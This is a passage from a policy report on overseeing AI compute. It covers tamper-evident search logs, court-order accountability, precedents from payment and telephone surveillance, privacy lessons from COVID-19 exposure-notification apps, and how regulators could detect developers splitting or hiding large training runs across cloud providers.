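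To prove that entry C is in the log, the keeper gives the auditor an inclusion proof, which consists of the hash of D, AB and EFGH. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash to get CD, adds AB to get ABCD, and adds EFGH to get a root. If this matches the published root, C is in the log. The proof takes three hashes for eight entries because 2^3 = 8, and about 20 for a million entries because 2^20 is just over a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes.

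A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the keeper published the root ABCD when the log had four entries. After four more entries, the keeper supplies EFGH, and the auditor checks that ABCD and EFGH together produce the new root. The check would fail if the keeper had removed or changed any of the first four entries.

Log entries are sometimes as easy to guess as company identifiers, so the keeper should add a long random number to each one before hashing it. The tree needs only the hashes, so when an entry's retention period ends, the keeper can delete its text and random number without breaking later proofs. Everyone also has to get the root from the same public place, or the keeper could show one log to the auditor and another to a court.

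### Proving that a secret search followed its approval

A Merkle tree shows that nobody has altered an entry, but not that the search matched its approval. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that addresses this second problem for American court orders requiring technology companies to hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders and forbid the company to tell the customer. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent, and that people can't appeal orders they don't know about. Abuse also occurs. In 2016, the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

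In the proposed system, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public log, along with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its data request and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can check the proofs without learning whose data the agency wanted. When the seal expires, the judge opens the commitment, and the public can confirm that the order is the original. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that it matches one of, say, 1,000 recent orders.

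The courts also use secure computation to publish national totals without showing each other their own figures. Each judge splits a figure into 12 shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. Together, the 12 courts can calculate the national total, but even 11 of them pooling their shares can't work out a judge's figure.

| Task | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| Producing a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
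| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments |
| Checking a match with one order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |
| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Counting how many judges exceeded some number of orders | Tens of minutes in the larger tests |

Frankle and colleagues ran these tests on one 16-core computer with invented data, and they timed the adding up of figures only from when the appeals courts had all the shares. Still, courts that publish statistics once or twice a year could tolerate much slower results. In an announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL (2018), Smith called the system a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt the idea.

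The proofs in the tests cover simple facts, such as whether two documents name the same email address. For compute, they could show that the customer code in a search matches the one in the approval, but not that the official had good reason to suspect that customer. A regulator that deals with a few dozen providers would get most of the benefit from a Merkle tree and an auditor who can read the entries. The proofs would be worth adding if the public, or a foreign government whose companies rent American chips, didn't trust the auditor.

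Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force anyone to log honestly. If an agency logs one request and sends another, the company can notice and tell the judge. If the agency and the company collude, they can log nothing, and the system then depends on a judge asking for the log entries when the data is used as evidence in court. This safeguard is weak for compute oversight because a regulator may use what it learns to decide which developers to question and never bring a case.

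### Two precedents

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Program gives overseers live access to government searches. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over messages that might help trace terrorists' money. An agreement with the EU has covered the data from Europe since 2010. The Treasury holds a copy of the messages for up to five years, and analysts must enter a search's connection to terrorism before running it. Three full-time overseers appointed by SWIFT and one appointed by the European Commission can watch searches as they happen, ask for more justification, and block them.

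The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) records 29,807 searches in the three years to November 2021. The overseers checked all of them within one working day, questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260, whose search terms were too broad. In the previous 35 months, they had blocked 53 of 39,020, or one in 736. The rate may have risen because analysts became less careful or because overseers became stricter.

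The Treasury doesn't pass on any results until the overseers have finished, so even a late objection can prevent some harm. The workload is also manageable, since four overseers splitting an average of 828 searches a month equally would each check about ten per working day. A compute regulator would probably make far fewer searches, so its auditor could review every one.

The EU's review team separately examined 20 searches and found no violations, but this is weak evidence. If 1 percent of all searches had been improper, a random sample of 20 would have had only an 18 percent chance of including one. The team also couldn't see some details of these searches, because they concerned ongoing investigations.

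The US telephone-records program had stricter approval but worse results. Until 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' call records in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. The USA FREEDOM Act then left the records with the phone companies, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each search term, such as a phone number. The companies supplied the records for that number and the numbers it had been in contact with.

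Even though the companies kept the records, the NSA received about 534 million call records in 2017, including duplicates, under orders that covered 40 targets. It had no authority to receive some of these records, which the companies sent because of errors in their data. It couldn't reliably separate them from the rest, so in 2018 it began deleting all the call records it had received under the new law. According to a separate statement in a report by the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), the NSA put considerable effort into fixing such problems, but they recurred. The program cost over $100 million in three years. The NSA stopped using it in 2019, and the program's legal authority expired in March 2020.

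| | Payment records | Telephone records after 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the full records | The Treasury | Phone companies |
| Who can stop a search | Overseers, usually while it is running | A court, beforehand |
| Scale | 29,807 searches in three years | 534 million records in one year |
| Main weakness | The government holds data on many people it doesn't suspect | Nobody reliably checked the answers against the orders |

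A compute scheme should combine the better feature of each program. Providers would keep the records, so a thief who broke into the regulator's systems would find only the answers to past searches. An overseer could also block a search in progress. Before sending an answer, the provider's software should check it against the approved question and withhold it if it covers more customers than the approval allows.

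### What a log can't do

An overseer who enforces the rules can't stop a search that collects far too much data if the rules allow it. In the payments program, the largest intrusion happens before any analyst runs a search, when the Treasury requests four weeks of messages at a time by message type and region. Europol, the EU's police agency, has to verify that each request is as narrow as possible. It received 33 requests in the three years, took two days on average to check each one, and never had to ask for supplemental information. Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes Europol's data-protection supervisors, who saw a clear tension between narrowing the requests and the nature of the program. They left it to legislators to decide whether transferring massive data sets, "mostly of non-suspects", was proportionate.

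If a compute law allowed searches of "all customers using AI chips," auditors would have a complete log of those searches and find no violation. The law therefore has to limit the searches themselves, for example by requiring a judge's approval for any search that returns records on more than ten customers.

A search log also doesn't record copying done outside the search system. In May 2017, staff loaded several batches of payment data onto new hardware that proved too slow. They moved the data to faster machines but forgot to delete the first copy, and nobody discovered the mistake until October 2018. By then, the Treasury had kept some of the data beyond the five-year limit. No analyst had searched the extra copy, so it didn't appear in the search log. The program's auditors now check for such copies too, though an official who photographs a screen would be even harder to catch.

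Even a complete log of searches does little good unless someone with the power to act on it reads it. Before 2019, the EU's overseer lacked some of the necessary security clearances for part of a review period and had to review the searches from that time afterwards. This left SWIFT's appointee as the only one checking searches as they happened. A compute law could avoid this by forbidding searches until the auditor has full access.

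### Secrecy and notice to customers

Officials will sometimes have good reason to keep a search secret, such as a risk that the developer will destroy evidence. The Treasury also declines to publish how much payment data it receives, arguing that terrorists could work out which regions and message types it watches and avoid them. That argument is much weaker for compute, because the reporting threshold is public and a customer can't erase the provider's billing records.

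Secrecy also prevents the target of a search, who is the person most likely to object, from challenging it. Frankle and colleagues cite Smith's view that companies prefer to cooperate because it costs less than a legal challenge, and agencies rarely appeal a refusal for fear of setting a bad precedent. Higher courts therefore get few chances to correct a judge who approves too much.

Notice should therefore be the default, and a judge should have to approve any delay. A customer whose declared compute the regulator is merely checking can hear about it the same day. If the regulator suspects concealment, the judge could delay notice for 90 days and renew the delay only for fresh reasons. The notice should then go out automatically on the date in the log, so that it doesn't depend on anyone remembering. (Opening a sealed name is different, because the customer should normally have a chance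 to object first.)

If the provider compares 5,000 customers' totals with a threshold and returns codes for two of them, only those two customers need individual notice. Published counts can include the others without notifying each one. The counts should give both the number of searches and the number of customers whose records officials received, because the telephone program's 40 targets gave little idea of how many people it affected.

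Publishing a log entry can alert a suspect. Frankle and colleagues warn that in an area with little crime, just knowing that a particular judge approved surveillance could lead a criminal group to change its behavior. Very few developers train at the largest scale, so a new log entry could alert them in the same way. The regulator should publish the root at the same time every week, adding a dummy entry if there were no searches, and give the number of real entries only to the auditor.

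### A specification for legislation

Each log entry should contain:

- the search number, date and time;
- the official who asked and the person who approved or refused;
- the purpose, the legal basis and the facts that justify the search;
- the exact question, including the types of record and dates it covers;
- the provider, and a code for each customer whose records it returned;
- the number of records in the answer, and a hash of the answer;
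- everyone who later received a copy;
- the dates for notifying the customers and deleting the answer.

The other provisions could read as follows. The periods and amounts are suggestions for a scheme with a few hundred searches a year.

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Access | Officials may obtain customer records only through the logged interface, except under a court order. |
| Logs | The regulator and each provider keep separate logs and publish their roots every week. |
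| Auditor | The legislature appoints an auditor for one six-year term, with a separate budget and full security clearance. |
| Powers | The auditor reviews every search within one working day, and can block it, order officials to delete the answer or suspend an official's access. |
| Use of answers | Officials may not act on an answer or share it until the auditor has finished. |
| Published counts | Every six months, the auditor publishes the number of searches, refusals, blocked searches, affected customers and delayed notices. |
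| Officials | Knowingly searching without approval, or falsifying a log, is a crime. |
| Providers | A provider pays up to $1 million for each answer it gives outside the interface, unless it reports the mistake within two days. |
| Customers | A customer receives a fixed payment for each unlawful search of its records. |

The fine for providers is meant to discourage collusion, which would not appear in either log. A provider that hopes for government contracts may be tempted to answer an official's informal email request. Protecting and rewarding employees who report such requests would make the requests harder to hide.

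## What the COVID-19 exposure-notification apps showed about privacy by design

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments released phone apps to find people who had been near someone infected. Some of these apps collected lists of who had met whom on a central server, while others worked without giving the government such a list. The latter are the largest test so far of a monitoring system designed to collect as little data as possible.

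### Matching on the phone or on a server

Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, describe the best-known decentralized design, usually called DP-3T. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Each day, the phone replaces its secret key with a hash of the previous day's key.
2. From that key it calculates a list of random-looking codes and broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order. If it changes code every 15 minutes, it needs 96 a day.
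3. Nearby phones store the codes they receive for 14 days, along with the date and the signal strength, which gives a rough idea of distance.
4. A user who tests positive can upload the key for the first day on which they were contagious. The health authority authorizes the upload, and the phone switches to a new random key.
5. Every other phone regularly downloads the uploaded keys, recalculates the codes and looks for them in its own memory. If it finds a long enough contact at close range, it warns its owner.

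Suppose Ana and Ben share a train on Tuesday and Ana tests positive on Friday. Ana's phone uploads Tuesday's key. Ben's phone uses that key to recalculate Ana's codes, finds two that it received on the train, and warns him. Because Ben's phone does the matching, the server receives no record that they met. Ben's phone can also hash the key to calculate Ana's keys for Wednesday and Thursday, but not Monday's, because nobody can run the hash backward.

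Apple and Google built a similar system into iOS and Android. It uses a new random key each day, which makes it harder to link an infected person's codes from different days.

Both versions reveal some information. Once Ana's key is public, anyone who has recorded Bluetooth signals around the city can recognize the codes her phone sent. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that DP-3T protects infected users less well than others. If Ben had been near only one person that week, he would also have known from the warning who was infected.

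France and Singapore chose centralized systems. The French app used ROBERT, a protocol from the French research institute Inria and Germany's Fraunhofer AISEC.

| | DP-3T and Apple–Google | ROBERT (France) | TraceTogether (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the codes | Each phone | The server | The server |
| What an infected user uploads | Keys to their own codes | Codes their phone received | Codes their phone received |
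| Who calculates the risk | Each phone | The server | The server |
| How a contact finds out | Their phone warns them | Their phone asks the server | The authorities contact them |

In the centralized systems, an infected user uploads the codes their phone received from nearby phones, in effect a list of contacts. Because the server issued the codes, it can match them to accounts and gradually build a record of who met whom and when. ROBERT's designers proposed sending the codes through an anonymous network to prevent this. Troncoso and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, thought that would be ineffective.

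### How well the apps worked

The best evidence for the decentralized design comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service (NHS) launched an app on the Apple–Google system in September 2020. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimates in two ways how many cases the app prevented by the end of that year. The first estimate, 284,000 cases (range 108,000 to 450,000), comes from a model based on the number of warnings and the share of warned users who later tested positive. The second, 594,000 cases (range 317,000 to 914,000), comes from comparing neighboring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch. About 1.9 million cases occurred in the same period.

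App use was not randomized, so people in areas with more users may also have been more careful in other ways. But a change to the app's settings provides some evidence that the effect was real. In late October 2020, the NHS lowered the risk threshold for warnings, and the number of warnings per infected user nearly tripled. The estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model's estimate depends on the number of warnings, so it would have risen anyway, but the comparison between areas also showed a larger effect.

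In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (2023), Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues extended the modeling to the app's first full year and estimated that it prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths. The range for cases is wide, from 450,000 to 1.4 million, mainly because they had to assume how much people reduced risky contacts after a warning. Their central assumption was a 60 percent reduction until mid-May 2021 and 40 percent afterwards.

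A Belgian app that also used the Apple–Google system performed much worse. For *Individual level analysis of digital proximity tracing for COVID-19 in Belgium*, Geenen, Raymenants and colleagues (2023) asked infected university students and their contacts about it. Of the infected students, 46 percent used the app, and 49 percent of those users uploaded their keys. Of their contacts, 45 percent used the app, and it warned 43 percent of the ones it should have warned. Multiplying the four figures gives about 4 percent of contacts who received a warning. Ordinary contact tracing found about ten times as many cases.

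The British and Belgian results can both be right, because the two studies measured different things in different places. An app that misses most contacts may still prevent many infections in a country with millions of cases.

Australia's centralized app, COVIDSafe, achieved very little. More than 7 million people had registered by October 2020. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), commissioned by the government, gives these figures for New South Wales from May to October 2020:

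| | Number |
|---|---|
| Infected people aged 13 or over, excluding cases from abroad | 620 |
| Those whose app data contact tracers obtained | 92 |
| Contacts the app flagged | 205 |
| Flagged people who were not close contacts | 126 |
| Close contacts that tracers had already found | 62 |
| New close contacts | 17 |

Contact tracers identified more than 25,000 close contacts in the same period without Australia's COVIDSafe app. The app found no new contacts in Victoria or Queensland. State and territory health officials didn't use the system during the last period covered by the Australian Department of Health's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023).

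Centralized data did help in one case. According to the Australian Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), one user's data showed that people had been exposed at a known venue on a date that tracers had missed. Tracers then found 544 more contacts, two of whom tested positive. An app that warned only the phone's owner would not have given officials this information.

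The contrast between Britain and Australia is weak evidence that centralization itself makes an app less effective. Australia had few infections to trace, and Victoria was under lockdown for much of the period. Apple also prevented apps that moved the data off the phone from running Bluetooth constantly in the background, so Australia's app, COVIDSafe, often missed encounters on iPhones.

### Police access in Singapore

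When Singapore introduced TraceTogether in 2020, the government promised to use the data only to contain the virus (Bloomberg News, *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes*, 2021). In January 2021, it disclosed that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal-investigation law. The government later admitted that it should have said so earlier (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). Many residents said they felt betrayed (The Jakarta Post, *Singapore limits contact tracing data access after outcry*, 2021).

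The police had asked for the data only once, after a murder in May 2020. A minister told Parliament that they learned nothing useful because the suspect hadn't installed the app (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2021).

On February 2, 2021, Singapore's Parliament limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) explains that officials who misused the data could face a fine of up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, two years in prison, or both. Agencies also had to delete the data as soon as practicable once the pandemic was over and the system had closed. The government promised that an officer of at least inspector rank would make each request, the Criminal Investigation Department would approve it, and a log would record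 who saw the data. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) noted that only Parliament could change the list of crimes. In September, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) reported that the police had not used the data for investigations from February to August.

The actual intrusion was therefore small. But the police needed no change to the app and no new law to get access, because their general powers already covered any data the government held. Under DP-3T, the server would have held no contact lists for the police to obtain, though they could still have tried to read the codes stored on a seized phone.

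Australia also stored contact data centrally, but emergency rules limited the data to contact tracing from the day its COVIDSafe app launched, and Parliament put the protections into law 18 days later. A country can therefore store data centrally without giving police access to it. But a legal ban is weaker protection than not collecting the data, because a later legislature can repeal the ban.

Decentralization doesn't remove every risk of this kind. *Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* (2021) warns that building contact tracing into the operating system creates a dormant capacity for mass surveillance. It also argues that the Apple–Google system has no technical barrier to stop a health authority from building a centralized app on top of it.

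### What decentralization cost

Health authorities using the Apple–Google system couldn't see who had infected whom or where infections were spreading. Troncoso and colleagues chose not to support research, locate outbreaks or check whether infected people stayed at home, because they thought catching a few irresponsible users would not justify reducing everyone else's privacy.

Authorities also found it hard to measure how well the apps worked. To protect privacy, the NHS app sent its daily data anonymously, so Kendall and colleagues couldn't tell whether positive results entered on different days came from the same user. The share of infected users who agreed to warn their contacts is also uncertain. Wymant and colleagues put it at 72 percent for the first three months, while Kendall and colleagues estimated 40 to 55 percent for a year that included those months. Geenen and colleagues got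 clearer answers by questioning people individually, but this required a large testing program and many telephone interviews.

Centralized systems can have the same problem if their privacy rules are strict enough. Contact tracers in Australia had to read COVIDSafe data on a screen and type it into their own systems. For its evaluation, Abt Associates couldn't get even de-identified data on users' ages and other basic characteristics.

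The decentralized design also gave two companies a great deal of power over public health policy. Apple and Google decided what apps using their system could collect, and they and Britain's privacy regulator approved the NHS app's design. Governments that wanted central records had to work around Apple's limits on Bluetooth. Australia partly managed this with an update in December 2020, after which the average upload rose from 2,000 exchanges between phones to about 4,500. But only 44 infected users uploaded their data between mid-November 2020 and mid-May 2021, compared with 735 before that, so the improvement had little chance to help in those months.

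### How far the comparison with compute reporting goes

The apps support making decisions where the data already is. A compute provider can compare each customer's total with the reporting threshold on its own machines and send the regulator nothing about customers below it. The regulator can still set the threshold, and could lower it without first collecting every customer's records. When the NHS lowered its app's risk threshold, millions of phones applied the new setting without sending their contact lists to anyone.

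Compute reporting is easier than contact tracing in one respect, because a provider can count a customer's chips without the customer's cooperation. A contact-tracing app works only if both people in an encounter use it. In late 2020, 28 percent of the population of England and Wales had the app. If users were spread evenly, both people would have had it in only about 8 percent of encounters.

The comparison is much weaker on motives. People who installed the apps could protect their friends and families, yet they often failed to upload their keys. Troncoso and colleagues assumed that users would act responsibly, but a regulated firm may gain by hiding a training run.

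Partial participation is also less useful in a compute scheme than in an exposure-notification app. Wymant and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point of the population using the app reduced cases by 0.8 to 2.3 percent, so it was useful even though most people didn't have it. A compute scheme that covers four of the five largest developers may miss the only run that needed oversight.

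False alarms were also more acceptable for the apps than they would be in compute oversight. Only about 6 percent of the people warned by the NHS app later reported a positive test, similar to the rate for close contacts found by ordinary tracing. Asking 16 healthy people to stay at home for every infected one may be reasonable in a pandemic, but it would be harder to defend investigating 16 law-abiding companies for every one that broke the rules.

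The apps' anonymous codes also relied on having millions of users to hide each person's identity. Too few developers train at the largest scale for codes to hide them in the same way, so a compute scheme has to rely more on legal limits. Singapore's experience suggests that a compute law should explicitly override general police powers over the regulator's files before the regulator receives its first report.

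The law should also specify the statistics needed to judge the scheme, such as how many customers providers checked, how many they reported and how many of those reports proved wrong. Otherwise, the regulator may not be able to tell whether a lack of reports means there were no large runs or providers missed them. If the scheme relies on features controlled by NVIDIA or a few cloud companies, the government should settle what data those companies must supply before it depends on them. It will have less bargaining power afterwards, and a government that hosts none of these companies may have very little even beforehand.

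## Testing whether collecting less lets evasion through

Users of the COVID-19 apps had little to gain by fooling them, but a developer that hides a training run may escape safety duties, publicity or an export ban. It could try to do so in several ways:

- structuring, which means splitting the run among accounts or providers so that each part stays under the reporting threshold;
- renting chips under a false identity or through shell companies;
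- disguising training as some other kind of work;
- using its own data centers, where it writes the records itself, or chips in a country with looser rules.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish between splitting a run into parts that follow one another and splitting it into parts that run at the same time and exchange updates. They consider sequential splitting the easiest and cheapest, because the computing hardly changes.

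### The case for full records

The developer in the earlier example uses 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, which adds up to more than 10^26. Only someone who can see all three bills would notice this, and no one can under a scheme that leaves each bill with its provider.

Shell companies pose a similar problem. Two customers with different names may pay from the same bank account, or their administrators may log in from the same address. A regulator with full records could search for such overlaps years later, including kinds that nobody had thought of when the providers made the records. If the scheme never collected the account numbers, or deleted the logins after six months, the regulator could not find the overlaps that data would have shown.

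Bank customers have responded to reporting thresholds this way. From 1972 to 1985, according to Egan and Heim, American regulators didn't enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. In 1985, the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reports then rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, so splitting a deposit to avoid a report is illegal even if the money was legally obtained. A compute law needs a similar offense. Without one, a developer could legally avoid the threshold by splitting its run among several providers. Even with one, prosecutors would need to combine those providers' records to prove the offense.

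Banking also shows the limits of collecting more data. The 2024 budget funded 350 staff at the Treasury bureau that receives banks' 20.8 million currency reports a year, or nearly 60,000 reports per person. Other agencies search the reports too, but people can't have read more than a small share of them. Although an unread report may still help an investigator who later searches for a name, a regulator with this many reports can probably hold evidence of structuring without noticing it.

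A single bank can expose structuring among its own customers by adding up each person's cash transactions for the day, which requires only the person's identity and the amounts. The equivalent for compute is a total for each customer across all providers, which is far less data than a full set of records.

### Whether a hidden run needs more than ten providers

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes structuring difficult even before anyone combines the providers' records. They would set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train existing models. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to split the run among more than ten providers to keep each part below the threshold, and few companies could supply parts that large.

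The general relation is:

providers needed to stay unseen = run size ÷ floor

The floor is the smallest amount of compute that a provider reports to someone who can add it to other providers' figures. If providers report only above the legal threshold, the floor is that threshold. To evade detection, the developer must stay below the floor at every provider, so the table gives the smallest whole number of providers above the ratio of run size to floor. The first two run sizes come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), which cites an outside estimate for GPT-5.

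| Run | Operations | Providers, floor of 10^26 | Providers, floor of 10^25 | Providers, floor of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1 | 7 | 67 |
| Run at the 2023 US threshold | 10^26 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Run ten times as large | 10^27 | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |

The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations, but it assumes the runs worth catching are that large. GPT-5 was probably below 10^26, and Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were too. Their developers could have trained each model with a single provider without crossing the threshold, so they had no need to evade it.

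Whether only a few providers could run a part depends on the size of the parts. A provider needs about 30,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization to complete one-eleventh of a 10^27 run in 90 days. For a run of 10^26 and a floor of 10^25, it needs only about 3,000, which many more companies can offer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading labs together probably account for less than half of the world total, which leaves plenty of capacity elsewhere, though much of it may belong to the same few cloud companies. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that only a handful of firms could afford to build many small data centers, which keeps the list of companies to watch short.

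A regulator should count the capable providers rather than assume there are few. If 30 companies could each supply an equal part of a 10^26 run, the floor has to be about 3 × 10^24.

### Training across distant sites

Heim and colleagues also expected a split run to suffer serious logistical and performance problems. This objection has weakened since 2024. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers. Newer methods let the sites exchange updates much less often, so slower connections are enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training language models across distant data centers that also copes better with hardware failures. Rahman cites a feasibility study of a single 10-gigawatt training system spanning 23 large sites, joined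 by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable.

Developers have an innocent reason to split a run across sites, because a single location often can't supply enough power, so heavy traffic between sites is weak evidence of evasion. But a company that hides a run among eleven competing providers has to pass eleven sets of customer checks, while one that links its own data centers needs no outside contracts. Splitting a run also costs far more near 10^26 operations than for smaller runs, according to Rahman's simulations of runs spread over many small sites.

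*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that distributed training could make large runs harder to detect physically within a decade. This is a serious problem for monitoring through satellite images and power meters, but less so for monitoring through bills. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods don't reduce the compute a run needs, so somebody still has to pay for the same number of chip-hours.

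Decentralized training, in which many volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge, is harder to oversee because there is no single customer whose bills a regulator could add up, even with full records. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that such training is growing about 20-fold a year and is technically feasible at the largest scale, but is unlikely to gather enough compute for that this decade.

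### Joining records without pooling them

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest that providers compare their customers through private set intersection, which reveals only the names that appear on both lists. One common version works as follows:

1. Each provider lists its customers above an agreed floor. A public procedure turns each company's identifier into a number, h.
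2. Provider A raises its numbers to a secret power, a, and sends them to Provider B. Provider B does the same with its own secret power, b.
3. Each provider raises the numbers it received to its own secret power and returns them in the same order.
4. A company on both lists now has the same value on each, because (h^a)^b equals (h^b)^a. All other values differ and reveal nothing about who the customers are.

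Provider A still learns that one of its customers also buys from a competitor, which is commercially sensitive. The providers could avoid this by sending the doubly scrambled lists to the regulator instead of back to each other.

The method also shows only that a company is on both lists, not how much compute the company used in total, and it covers only customers large enough to be listed. Heim and Egan would compare customers who are approaching the threshold, and elsewhere suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of it. If the lists started at 50 percent, a developer that split a 10^26 run equally among three providers would appear on none of them.

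Secure summation fixes the first of these weaknesses. Each provider splits a customer's total into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two independent offices, labeled with the customer's code. In this example, one unit is 10^25 operations and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 100.

| Provider | Customer's total | Sent to first office | Sent to second office |
|---|---|---|---|
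| A | 4 | 71 | 33 |
| B | 4 | 15 | 89 |
| C | 4 | 62 | 42 |
| Sum | 12 | 48 | 64 |

Neither office can work out any provider's figure from the numbers it holds. Adding 48 and 64 gives 112, and subtracting 100 leaves 12, so the customer has passed the threshold of 10 units. With a further secure calculation, the offices can disclose only the codes over the threshold and keep every other total hidden. They still see how many providers entered each code, and they could read everything if they secretly cooperated.

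A simpler design uses a low internal floor. Each provider sends the regulator a code and a rounded compute total for every customer above the floor, with no name, dates or chip type. The regulator's software adds up the totals for each code and requests a full pseudonymous report only when the sum passes 10^26 operations. The regulator learns more than it would from secure summation, but the providers need nothing beyond the codes.

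Seferis and Fist conclude that a scheme of this general kind could probably detect structuring. They assume that providers verify customers and report large jobs under identifiers, which needn't be legal names. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can train the largest models, though they say the exact number doesn't matter.

### What a lower floor costs

With a floor of 3 × 10^24 operations, a developer would need at least 34 providers to hide a run of 10^26. The floor would also cover any customer that kept about 240 H100s busy for a year, including many start-ups and some university laboratories. A floor of 10^24 would cover any customer that kept about 80 busy for that long.

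Providers would also have to verify identities at the lower level, because a code is useless if it doesn't belong to the right company. If they verified customers only at 10^25, a tenth of the reporting threshold, a company could split a run across twelve unverified accounts at a single provider, keeping each below that level while exceeding 10^26 in total. Heim and colleagues think a provider can detect a run split across its own data centers fairly easily, since it sees all the traffic and bills, but it shouldn't have to guess whether accounts have the same owner.

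The period over which the regulator adds up the totals matters as much as the floor. If the totals restart every January, a developer that trains over the new year gets a second allowance at each provider and needs only 17 providers instead of 34. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within about 18 months, since a model that takes three years to train will be outdated. A rolling 18-month total would therefore catch most sequential structuring.

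Detection and data minimization do conflict here. Changing the codes every year keeps the regulator from building up a company's history, but calculating a rolling total requires linking the company's old code to its new one. The two summation offices could link the codes and disclose only totals above the threshold, which is probably the best reason to accept the extra complexity.

For compute use below the floor, Heim and Egan would have the government collect regional totals every six months. A sharp rise in small-scale use from one country could indicate structuring, but it could also mean that business is growing. The totals wouldn't show which customers to investigate.

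### Shell companies and disguised work

Every method of joining records fails if one developer appears as several unrelated companies. Heim and Egan want providers to identify each customer's beneficial owners and key staff. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying the enhanced checks that banks use, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on owners. These checks are affordable because there are so few customers of that size. But AI is making false documents easier to produce, and a well-funded group can hire directors with clean records.

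Full records have an advantage here because they can show that two shell companies share an account number or an address. Providers could recover part of this advantage by scrambling payment account numbers and directors' identity numbers in the same way as company identifiers. A match would show the regulator that two supposedly unrelated customers are linked, without revealing the number they share. This method finds only exact matches in fields chosen in advance, and a careful evader would use separate accounts. Such an evader would probably also escape a search of full records.

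Disguising a workload doesn't reduce the number of operations billed, so it works only against a scheme that ignores large customers who seem not to be training. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that a 10^26-operation training run on rented chips would cost at least $350 million, so a disguise that required a fifth more computing would add at least $70 million. Heim and colleagues think such costs could rule out many disguises, though a government might be willing to pay.

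A developer may not need to disguise its training if the law counts too little of the compute involved. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, the first stage of training used 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that developers now also rely on generating synthetic data, training on other models' outputs and teaching models to reason, and that rules often leave this work out. A provider's compute total includes all such work done on its chips, so a crude total can be harder to evade than a detailed declaration of each run.

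### In-house and foreign computing

Collecting more data does little to catch a firm that trains on its own chips, because a firm willing to falsify its usage total can falsify its hardware logs too, so the regulator needs evidence from outside the firm. For developers that hide their chips altogether, Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting and registration of smaller clusters, none of which requires collecting data on ordinary cloud customers.

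No national system of records can cover computing abroad. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, risky projects will move to places with less scrutiny. The Bureau of Industry and Security is trying to limit this by controlling the chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

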